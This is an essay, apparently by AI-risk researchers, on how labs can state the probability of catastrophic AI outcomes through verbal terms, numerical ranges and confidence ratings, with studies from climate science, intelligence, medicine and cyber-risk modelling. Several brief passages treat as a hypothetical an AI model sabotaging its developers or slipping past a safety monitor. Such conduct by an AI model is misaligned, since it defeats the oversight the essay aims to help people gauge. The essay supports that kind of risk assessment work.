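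Even a single reader gives a phrase a range of meanings. When experimenters asked people for the lowest and highest probability that a term could stand for, the typical gap was about 10 percentage points for "almost impossible" and more than 50 for "possible". *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) described such ranges with membership functions, which score each probability from 0, if the word does not fit it at all, to 1, if it fits perfectly. For one person, "unlikely" might score 1 at 20%, 0.5 at 35% and 0 at 60%.

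These functions differ in shape as well as position. In a later experiment, about two-thirds of the functions for "unlikely" rose to a peak and fell away on both sides, while a quarter kept rising as the probability approached zero. To the first kind of reader, a one-in-a-million event may be a poor example of something "unlikely", and a writer who uses the word for it may seem to be admitting to a larger chance. To the second kind, it is an excellent example. (Wallsten and Budescu suspect that some of the second group would have shown a peak too, had the experimenters offered probabilities closer to zero.)

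Readers also adjust a word to what they already believe about the event. American weather forecasters learn to use "chance" for rain probabilities of 30% to 50%. When researchers asked them about medicine, their average interpretation of "chance" was 39% for a twisted ankle being sprained and 18% for a flu jab having life-threatening effects. Years of professional use hadn't fixed the word's meaning outside their field. A reader who finds AI catastrophe far-fetched will probably take "unlikely" to mean a smaller number than a reader who has worried about it for years, so the word may do little to bring their estimates closer together.

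The severity of an outcome may have the opposite effect. In one study of medical scenarios, people gave the same phrase a higher probability when the consequence was worse. But severe illnesses also tend to be rarer, so the effects of severity and rarity are hard to separate. In another study, cancer patients responded similarly to a phrase whether the side effect it described was illness or death. We therefore can't say with much confidence whether describing an "unlikely" event as "catastrophic" makes readers raise or lower their estimate of its probability.

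*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews evidence that probability phrases are also directional, meaning that they draw attention either to the event happening ("it is possible") or to its not happening ("it is doubtful"). Kent had noticed this in a footnote. A 30% chance of something important is serious, but a writer who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than he intends. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), a study of 18 phrases, found that positive ones such as "likely" tended to lie closer to 50% than negative ones such as "unlikely". So a lab may make its safeguards sound more reliable by writing that they are "unlikely to fail" than by writing that they are "likely to hold", though the two mean the same on an official scale.

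"Low risk" is harder to interpret than any of these phrases because it combines the chance of harm with its severity, and often with a judgment about what is tolerable. One reader may take it to mean that the event is improbable, and another that the danger is acceptable given the benefits. Teigen also points out that people hedge out of politeness, as when doctors say a tumour is "possibly" malignant although they think it probably is. Patients often recognise this. A reader who suspects a lab of the same habit may interpret "low" as "moderate", even if the lab meant "low".

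### What readers made of the climate panel's terms

The best-studied official vocabulary is that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability that the authors had in mind for each one.

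One group of volunteers saw only the words, a second could also open the panel's translation table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term. When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of the estimates fell outside the panel's official ranges, nearly always because they were too close to 50%. A quarter of the volunteers thought that "very likely" meant less than 70%. The median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

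Including numbers in the sentence helped, but only partly. The share of estimates outside the official ranges fell to 41%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still well above the panel's limit of 10%. The wording of some sentences may have made the misreadings worse. One said that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who lost track of the two negatives would have given a very high number. Labs also combine two negatives when they argue that a monitor is unlikely to miss an attempt at sabotage.

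*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a follow-up that found the same pattern far beyond Illinois, with almost 11,000 usable responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than intended. Adding the numbers brought readers closer to the official meanings and made their interpretations more alike across languages, which would help a lab whose reports regulators read in translation. *Lost in translation*, another comparison, found that Chinese readers departed further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did, and varied more among themselves.

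Budescu also recommends changing the official ranges to fit ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues derived new cut-offs from American answers and tested them on British and Australian readers, the match between readers' answers and the ranges rose from 26% to around 40%. Changing the ranges may suit climate reports, but would not help much with catastrophic AI risk. Most people use "very unlikely" for chances well above the panel's range, so a lab that adopted ordinary usage would have even fewer words for chances of one in a thousand or less.

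The climate reports' authors disagreed about the findings. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one who thought the panel should consider them carefully and another, N. H. Ravindranath, who saw no reason for change. He said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and that none had seriously objected. But people who misread a word rarely know it, so they may not object. Kent's board members had raised no objection to "serious possibility", although they understood it differently from one another.

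### Whether a separate table is enough

Many organisations define their terms in a table in the document and leave readers to look them up. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested different ways of presenting the ranges from Directive 203. The researchers randomly assigned 924 people, about half of them in Australia, to read eight sentences from American intelligence reports in one of four formats. One group saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A second could click on a link to the full table, a third could hover over the term to see the range, and the fourth saw only the words.

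Readers gave a lowest and highest probability for each term, and the researchers measured how much this range overlapped with the directive's official range. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, while the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

Average overlap was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for those who had the numbers in brackets. The link and the hover text helped only slightly. Wintle and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Budescu's team in which people opened the linked table only one time in eight. The readers with brackets were to some extent just copying the figures in front of them, but those who copied the intended figure had at least received it, and some readers failed to do so even with the brackets.

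When the researchers later asked what each phrase meant "to you", people who had seen the directive's official ranges gave much the same answers as those who hadn't. A lab that defines "very unlikely" on page 3 therefore can't expect readers to still be applying that definition on page 150. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also reports that researchers consistently criticise the use of probability words alone.

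Budescu and colleagues also suggest letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows. An author might write "likely (66–85%)" in one place and "likely (80–90%)" in another. In the Illinois experiment, readers shown narrower ranges gave narrower answers, so they noticed the extra information.

Some people will read a system card only through a language model's summary, so it also matters how models interpret these words. Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models to put a number on how strongly a speaker believed a statement, based on the speaker's wording. Seven gave answers roughly like people's. But the models' answers depended much more than people's did on whether the statement was true, which should have been irrelevant. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty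 in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 matched human readings of some English phrases but not others. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but the results still suggest a check that a lab could run before publication, which is to ask several current models what probability its summary conveys.

### How much accuracy the bands cost

Even if every reader knew the official ranges, the words would still lose some information. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 6% chance must call it "very unlikely" under Directive 203, the same term she would use for 19%. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts on world politics. About 1,800 volunteers made them between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers rounded each numerical forecast to the midpoint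 of its verbal band and checked how much less accurate it became.

They scored the forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question this is the squared gap between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance to each of 100 events, and six of them happen. Her average score is

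(6 × 0.94² + 94 × 0.06²) / 100 = 0.0564.

The band for "very unlikely" runs from 5% to 20%, so its midpoint is 12.5%. With that figure in place of 6%, her average becomes

(6 × 0.875² + 94 × 0.125²) / 100 = 0.0606,

which is about 7% worse. The difference of 0.0042 is the square of the distance between 6% and 12.5%. This is true in general: if a forecaster's probabilities are right on average, rounding them worsens her expected score by the square of the distance she moves them.

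The table gives the average increase in Brier scores that Friedman and colleagues found. "Superforecasters" are the 2% who performed best in each year of the tournament.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three bands (low, moderate, high) | 12% | 236% |
| Two bands (as with "we judge") | 31% | 562% |

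The loss from the directive's seven bands is very small for most people. It becomes serious with three bands, and labs often rate risk on scales about that coarse. The superforecasters' percentages look large partly because their original scores were so low that even a small increase is large in percentage terms. The researchers assumed that readers would take each term to mean the middle of its official band. Budescu and Wintle found that readers often don't, so the loss in practice is probably larger.

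The results are also relevant to Kent's distinction between poets and mathematicians. Once the researchers had controlled for overall forecasting skill, neither education nor skill with numbers predicted who could make useful fine distinctions between probabilities. An hour of training in probability and working in a team both did. A lab could train its biologists and security engineers to give numbers without hiring statisticians.

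When the researchers divided the scale into seven equal bands, rounding forecasts near 0% and 100% made superforecasters much less accurate. Rounding there also made other forecasters less accurate on average, but it slightly improved their accuracy on the median question, apparently because many of their most extreme forecasts were too extreme. An assessor's estimate of "0.01%" may also be too extreme.

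### One in twenty and one in a million

Official scales have few terms for very low probabilities. Directive 203 has no term for anything below 1%. Teigen's comparison of scales shows that the climate panel and EFSA each have a single term for everything below 1% ("exceptionally unlikely" and "almost impossible", respectively). NATO's lowest term is "highly unlikely", for anything under 10%. An analyst who followed NATO's scale would use the same words for a one-in-twenty risk and a one-in-a-million risk, though the first is 50,000 times greater. If the event would kill ten million people, the expected death toll is 500,000 for the first risk and ten for the second.

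The Brier score barely penalizes such differences. If a forecaster gives a one-in-twenty danger a probability of one in a million, her expected score worsens by about 0.05², or 0.0025. That is less than the 0.0042 lost by rounding 6% to 12.5% in the earlier example, though any safety engineer would consider understating the danger far worse.

A logarithmic score is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. The penalty is the natural logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. If the disaster occurs, the penalty is about 3.0 for a forecast of one in twenty and 13.8 for a forecast of one in a million. Friedman and colleagues also tried a logarithmic score, but had to change forecasts of 0% to 1% because the penalty for a wrong 0% is infinite. Their study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a chance of one in a thousand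 from one in a hundred thousand.

A scale for catastrophic risk could go down in powers of ten, as in this sketch.

| Chance per year | Directive 203 term | Climate panel term | Average yearly deaths, if the event would kill 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | "remote", then "very unlikely" above 5% | "very unlikely" | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | none | "exceptionally unlikely" | 10,000 to 100,000 |
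| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | none | "exceptionally unlikely" | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none | "exceptionally unlikely" | 100 to 1,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | none | "exceptionally unlikely" | under 100 |

These bands would be better without names. The Illinois readers saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so they probably wouldn't distinguish "extremely", "exceptionally" and "extraordinarily" unlikely. A lab could write, "We put the chance of this event at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year." It would also need a way to say that it can't choose a band. Kent used "possible", without a modifier, for this purpose.

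Nobody has shown that readers would handle this scale well. In the report sentences that Budescu and Wintle showed people, the lowest term was "very unlikely", which covers chances up to 10% on one scale and 20% on the other. Wintle's team also asked what "almost no chance" meant outside a sentence, but even that term officially stands for 1–5%. Some people may treat every chance below one in a thousand as zero, and others may be alarmed to see any number beside the word "extinction". A lab could test this fairly cheaply by repeating Wintle's experiment with sentences from its own risk reports.

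### The case against numbers

Critics of numerical estimates worry most about false precision. Mark Lowenthal, an American intelligence veteran whom Friedman and colleagues quote, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In 2007 the National Intelligence Council declined to give numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Teigen reports that readers tend to find numbers more trustworthy than words and to associate them with expertise, which is a problem if a lab's figure is a guess.

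The tournament is a partial answer to Lowenthal, since forecasters conveyed real information through distinctions finer than the official bands. But they were predicting events an average of 76 days ahead, and could learn from the results. An assessor judging whether a model might one day sabotage its makers has no such feedback, so a wide range is a better answer than a single figure. "Between 0.01% and 1%" doesn't imply much rigour, but it is more informative than "low".

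Another argument is that people think better in words. The psychologist Alf Zimmer proposed that estimating in numbers takes more mental effort and invites bias, because people were using words for uncertainty long before probability theory existed. Wallsten and Budescu describe more closely controlled repeats of his experiments, which found that judgments in words and in numbers were about equally good. Some researchers have also defended vagueness because it leads people to act differently from one another, so that at least a few succeed. This benefit matters little when a single release decision exposes everyone to the same risk.

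Numbers might also distort decisions, for example if an executive remembers "2%" but forgets how uncertain the estimate was. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested concerns like this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker estimators. This suggests that labs may need to worry less about how numbers affect the executives who receive them than about overconfidence among the specialists who produce them.

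The experiments on accuracy and understanding don't remove a lab's motive to avoid blame by using vague words. If a lab writes "0.1%" and the catastrophe happens, people will remember the figure, even though one event can't show that it was wrong, whereas a lab that wrote "low" can argue about what it meant. Kent saw the same temptation among his colleagues, who looked for expressions that would convey a definite meaning while absolving them of responsibility.

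In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 65% preferred to express uncertainty to others in words, while 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. Over a third held both preferences, and almost none preferred to express it in numbers and receive it in words.

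## Stating confidence separately from probability

Readers can't tell from a probability alone how much evidence supports it. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election because a careful study shows that the race is even, or because she hasn't looked at the race at all. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) uses this example to show why analysts need to state their confidence as well as a probability.

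Organisations have used "confidence" to mean at least four things: how good the sources are, how far experts agree, how wide the range of plausible estimates is, and how much new evidence could move the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser combine expert agreement and the width of the range into one, the "range of reasonable opinion". They argue that analysts should report the resulting three separately, because each matters to a different part of a decision and a single rating mixes them up.

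### What a single rating hides

Friedman and Zeckhauser use "reliable evidence" to mean evidence about the case at hand, as opposed to what the analyst already believed. A doctor may tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it, or may say the same after a long series of tests. The doctor knows little about this particular patient until the tests are done.

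In standard decision theory, confidence in a probability shouldn't affect the choice, since a 1% chance counts the same however someone arrived at it. But many people think it is wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete justification. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence, because analysts had found none of the programme's other parts. Bush's policy required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike.

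The range of opinion mattered in the search for Osama bin Laden. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, whereas the CIA's error about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

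Treating agreement between experts and the width of their probability ranges as one measure loses information. Five experts can agree completely that a risk lies between 0.01% and 5% while each remains very uncertain about how large it is.

How far new information could move an estimate depends on the time and money available. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By spring 2011 the evidence was still circumstantial and his advisers still disagreed, but officials had run out of practical ways to learn more, and bin Laden might have left if they had kept waiting. The Syrian reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so Bush lost little by continuing to study it.

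Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a compound that might hold hostages. They varied the probability by 15 percentage points and also varied short statements about the reliability of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more. Each type of statement influenced the answers, although the effect of reliable evidence on support for acting just missed statistical significance.

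The officials then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that decision-makers should gather more information first. When analysts thought their assessment could change substantially, the average was between 5.2 and 5.3, however much the analysts disagreed. When they didn't expect it to change, the average was 5.0 if they disagreed significantly and 4.3 if they hardly disagreed. So disagreement made officials hesitate even when they had little to gain by waiting.

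In another experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three senses. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences varied systematically from question to question. This is good evidence that untrained people can tell the three apart, but not that doing so improves anyone's decisions.

### High, moderate and low in US intelligence

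American analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, sometimes with half-steps such as "low-to-moderate", based on how many sources they have, how good those sources are, whether they support one another, and how strong the analysts' own reasoning is. Under the definitions reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), high confidence generally means good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. Low confidence means the information is fragmented, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility.

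Nobody has explained how to combine source quality, gaps in knowledge and possible deception into one scale. Friedman and Zeckhauser also question the emphasis on the number of sources, because one decisive source can be enough.

The most common mistake is to read a confidence level as a probability. When the 2002 estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, a reader could have taken this to mean a 90% chance. It could also have meant that most analysts considered an estimate of 60% well founded. Readers can also mistake "low confidence" for "probably false".

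### The climate panel's grid

The IPCC, whose probability words readers so often misjudge, has a separate scale for confidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out how its authors should arrive at a rating:

1. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency.
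2. They rate agreement as low, medium or high, which places the finding in one of nine cells of a grid.
3. They choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams could give different levels to findings in the same cell.
4. If they can estimate a probability and have high or very high confidence in it, they may state the probability alone.

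When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so and give no confidence level. They also shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know, a rule that would have excluded the uninformed analyst's 50%. For every key finding, they must include a "traceable account" in the chapter of how they judged the evidence.

The IPCC's authors don't agree on how the confidence and likelihood scales relate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors what probability ranges they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely". Officially, each term has the same range whatever the confidence level, but the authors gave wider ranges when a term appeared with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". In earlier interviews that Kause and colleagues cite, some authors thought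 the two scales interchangeable, while others used confidence to judge the quality of the likelihood estimate.

Readers also cannot always tell what a rating applies to. Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation*, quote the panel's comparison of the last decade's carbon emissions with the remaining budget "likely to limit warming to 1.5C (medium confidence)". "Medium confidence" might apply to the comparison, the size of the budget or the chance of staying within 1.5°C.

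*Financial climate risk* (2024), a review, describes another problem with pairing low confidence and a very high or very low likelihood. An AI lab might easily write "exceptionally unlikely, low confidence" about a catastrophe. But an assessor who distrusts her evidence has little basis for such an extreme probability. She should probably raise her estimate, because the danger may be greater than she thinks.

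### GRADE in medicine

Many medical reviewers and guideline panels use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. An international working group began developing it in 2000. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so they may find strong evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure but weak evidence that it prevents deaths.

Randomised trials start at "high", and observational studies normally start at "low". Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, if their results conflict, if they involved different patients or treatments from the ones in question, if the estimate is imprecise, or if researchers have probably left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large or grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect. They print the final rating (high, moderate,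 low or very low) beside the estimated effect and its range. A guideline panel then decides whether to make a strong or a weak recommendation, taking into account harms, costs and what patients want.

The working group has changed what its levels mean. "High" originally meant that further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. Since 2011 it has meant that reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. This moved the definition from what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness to what they call range. The group made the change partly because better evidence is often not coming.

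Users sometimes think low certainty means that a treatment doesn't work, or that it rules out a strong recommendation. But a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on poor evidence if patients would otherwise probably die. Users can also miss how wide a range is. In 2023 the medical research network Cochrane published a review of face mask trials, which found with moderate certainty that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference to infections. Some commentators concluded that masks don't work. But the range for laboratory-confirmed infections was from 28% fewer to 42% more, and Cochrane's editor-in-chief called the results inconclusive.

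Labs could borrow GRADE's list of reasons for lowering a rating. A lab might say it lowered its confidence one step because it tested an earlier version of the model, and a second step because only three experts took part. Readers could then dispute a particular step.

### The split over the origin of COVID-19

US intelligence agencies have expressed likelihood, confidence and disagreement together in their assessments of how the COVID-19 virus first infected people. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, published in August 2021, described both natural exposure to an infected animal and a laboratory-associated incident as plausible. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that a natural origin was most likely, while one agency judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was most likely. Three others couldn't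 choose between the two explanations, and their analysts were split.

ODNI's fuller *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) explains that most of the agencies had no more than low confidence because the available information did little to distinguish between the two explanations. They disagreed largely because they gave different weight to intelligence reports and scientific papers, and to the gaps in each.

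Friedman and Zeckhauser's distinctions help here. The evidence was thin, since nobody outside China had clinical samples from the earliest cases, and opinion was divided. The estimates were also unlikely to change soon, because a conclusive answer would probably need China's cooperation, and China was resisting. A president who heard only "low confidence" might have waited for better evidence without knowing that it was unlikely to arrive soon.

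The agencies' drafting was inconsistent. In the summary they wrote that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered", but they dropped "probably" in the body of the fuller version. There they also added a "probably" that the summary lacked to the judgment on whether Chinese officials had known of the virus before the outbreak. They also put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids.

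"Most likely" was also vague, because with two explanations it means little more than a chance above 50%. An agency that put a natural origin at 52% and one that put it at 48% would have appeared on opposite sides, though they hardly disagreed. We can therefore learn very little about how far apart the agencies were from counting how many took each side.

In June 2023, ODNI (2023) named the Energy Department and the FBI as the two agencies that now favoured a laboratory origin for COVID-19, "although for different reasons", but left out their confidence levels. ProPublica reported low confidence for the Energy Department and moderate confidence for the FBI. The CIA, previously undecided, joined them in January 2025 with low confidence. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that sued for the records, reports in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins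 study* that a memo from that month also noted that two agencies had changed some of their confidence levels because of new reporting. The government redacted the agencies' names and their reasons.

News organisations varied in how they handled "low confidence". Fortune (2025) did it well, explaining that the CIA thought the evidence as a whole favoured a laboratory origin, but that its low confidence suggested the evidence was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". Others lost part of the judgment:

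- CBS News' *Intelligence agencies unlikely to find origins of COVID-19 without cooperation from China* reported in 2021 that agencies had "assessed with low confidence that the virus resulted naturally". Without "most likely", readers could easily have taken the confidence level for the probability.
- Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 origins remain a mystery, declassified report shows* (2023) combined the FBI's and the Energy Department's levels into "low-to-moderate confidence" that a laboratory leak was possible. Every agency already thought it possible, and these two thought it the most likely explanation.

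Politicians simplified further. The Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency's 'case' for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis* quotes Representative Mike Gallagher, who thought the 2021 summary could have been shortened to "we don't know". That fairly described the agencies as a group, though one of them had moderate confidence in an answer. By 2025 the White House had a web page titled *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19*. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then leaving office, issued a press release headlined "Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID". *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (DiResta, 2026) points out that the documents released with it contained no intelligence assessment that reached this conclusion, and that the origin remains uncertain.

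### Two models with the same 1% risk

Asha and Ben, the invented assessors, both put a risk at 1%, but only one of them had a test worth waiting for. A short calculation shows how much such a test is worth. Suppose a lab has assessed two models, A and B. It isn't sure how likely a catastrophe is if it releases either one, so for each model it gives weights to several possible probabilities.

| Model A: possible risk | Weight | Model B: possible risk | Weight |
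|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 25% | 0.1% | 70% |
| 1.0% | 50% | 1.0% | 20% |
| 1.1% | 25% | 7.3% | 10% |

The average for model B is

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 7.3% = 1%,

and the average for model A is also 1%. Now suppose that releasing a model brings benefits worth 2 units and a catastrophe would cost 100. (The costs of a real catastrophe might be far greater in proportion.) On average, releasing either model gains 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. If the lab must decide today and cares only about the average outcome, it should treat the two models the same way and release both.

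Further testing makes them different. Releasing is worthwhile as long as the risk is below 2%. Suppose a perfect test could reveal a model's true risk. Model A's is below 2% whatever the test finds, so the lab would release it anyway and the test is worth nothing. With model B, there is a 10% chance that the test reveals a risk of 7.3%. The lab would then hold the model back and avoid an average loss of 5.3 units. Its expected gain with the test is

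0.7 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.53 units,

compared with 1 unit without it. The lab should be willing to give up as much as 0.53 units for the test, which is more than a quarter of the benefit of release. A less accurate test would be worth less. If no practical test could tell the three possibilities apart, it would have no reason to delay model B either.

A rule based on an upper bound also treats the models differently. Suppose the lab may release a model only if it is at least 95% sure that the risk is below 2%. Model A passes easily, but Model B fails because the lab sees a 10% chance that the model's risk is 7.3%.

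Almost three-quarters of model B's average comes from the worst possibility, whose weight is probably the hardest to judge. If that weight should have been 25%, with the difference taken from the 0.1% row, the average would be about 2.1% and the lab should not release. Using an upper bound gives some protection against this kind of error. Anyone who trusts the averages will still find this rule too strict, since it blocks a release with the same expected gain as model A's. The rule also gives the lab a reason to draw its distribution too narrowly, because it could get model B approved by leaving out the bottom row.

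Reporting only the most likely value can understate the risk. In the same table, the most likely value for model B is 0.1%, a tenth of the average risk.

### Whether a range would do the job better

Given the confusion among climate authors and journalists, a simple alternative is to drop the confidence scale and give a range. "Between 0.1% and 7%" shows how wide the uncertainty is, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a second probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range or a full distribution to a likelihood word when authors have enough information. The climate authors Kause and colleagues surveyed already seem to have treated "medium confidence" partly as a wider range.

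But a range alone doesn't show what produced it. An assessor with strong prior beliefs and no evidence may give a very narrow range. A wide range may come from poor data, disagreement among experts, or a single question that a test could answer next week, and a decision-maker should respond differently to each. Assessors also need to state what share of the possibilities a range is meant to cover, since a 50% range is much narrower than a 95% range.

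Neither Friedman and Zeckhauser nor Kause and colleagues compared readers who saw a range with readers who saw a confidence rating, so the objection remains partly untested. Still, the officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment read descriptions, such as that analysts had "little" reliable evidence or that their assessment could change with further study, rather than a label like "moderate confidence". A lab could similarly give a range, then add one sentence about the evidence and another about what might change the estimate. That seems better than a label, which needs a definition that most readers won't look up.

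If a lab keeps a confidence scale, it can rate each end of a range separately. *ClimateX* (2023) reproduces the climate panel's estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 2°C (high confidence) and 5°C (medium confidence) of warming. The panel was more confident that warming would be at least 2°C than that it would be at most 5°C. For AI risk, the upper end matters most for safety, and assessors may well be less sure of it.

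## Where numerical estimates of AI risk come from

There have been no AI catastrophes, so assessors can't estimate the risk from past frequency, the way insurers can for floods. They can instead break a catastrophe into smaller events, some of which have happened before or can be tested, then estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Nuclear engineers used this method in the 1970s, and a few research groups now use it for AI.

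### A ransomware model, step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They defined each scenario by its attacker, target and method. In one, a gang of about ten skilled criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing application. The gang steals the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

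The researchers first estimated the yearly damage from such attacks without AI, as a product of four factors:

number of gangs × attacks per gang per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack.

Nobody publishes a count of gangs, so the researchers started from about 700 groups that use ransomware supplied by other criminals. They assumed that about a third were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of the relevant size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That left about 10 gangs. They estimated the number of attacks in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. They chose 200, giving most weight to the lowest figure, which was based on how much work ten people could do.

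They then split an attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. The low and high values here are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
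| Gathering data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

An attack has to get through every step, so the researchers multiplied the most likely values and got a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. The yearly total is

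10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

This result is less solid than it looks. Multiplying all the low values gives less than $30,000 a year, and multiplying all the high ones about $16 billion. Neither extreme is plausible, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Modellers therefore run a Monte Carlo simulation. They fit a probability distribution to each range, draw a random value from each distribution, multiply the values, and repeat this many thousands of times. From the resulting distribution, they can read an average or a level that 95% of the results fall below.

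The average often differs from the product of the most likely values, because many of the ranges are lopsided. For quantities such as the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues used a curve whose mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the most likely one. If the number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, the mean is 13.5.

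The distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year, so a reader can't use it to find the chance of an exceptionally bad year. The researchers recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately, which matters greatly for catastrophic risk.

### Adding AI to the model

To estimate how AI changes these factors, the team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, one with 40 hacking puzzles and the other with 40 real software flaws. They asked experts what value each factor would have if criminals had an AI that could reliably solve a given task but none harder.

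Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges, because there were ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. Only nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part, and they covered only this ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists, much as Barrett and colleagues had used simulated experts inside a safety case.

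On the scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the two sets of estimates of how much AI increases total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

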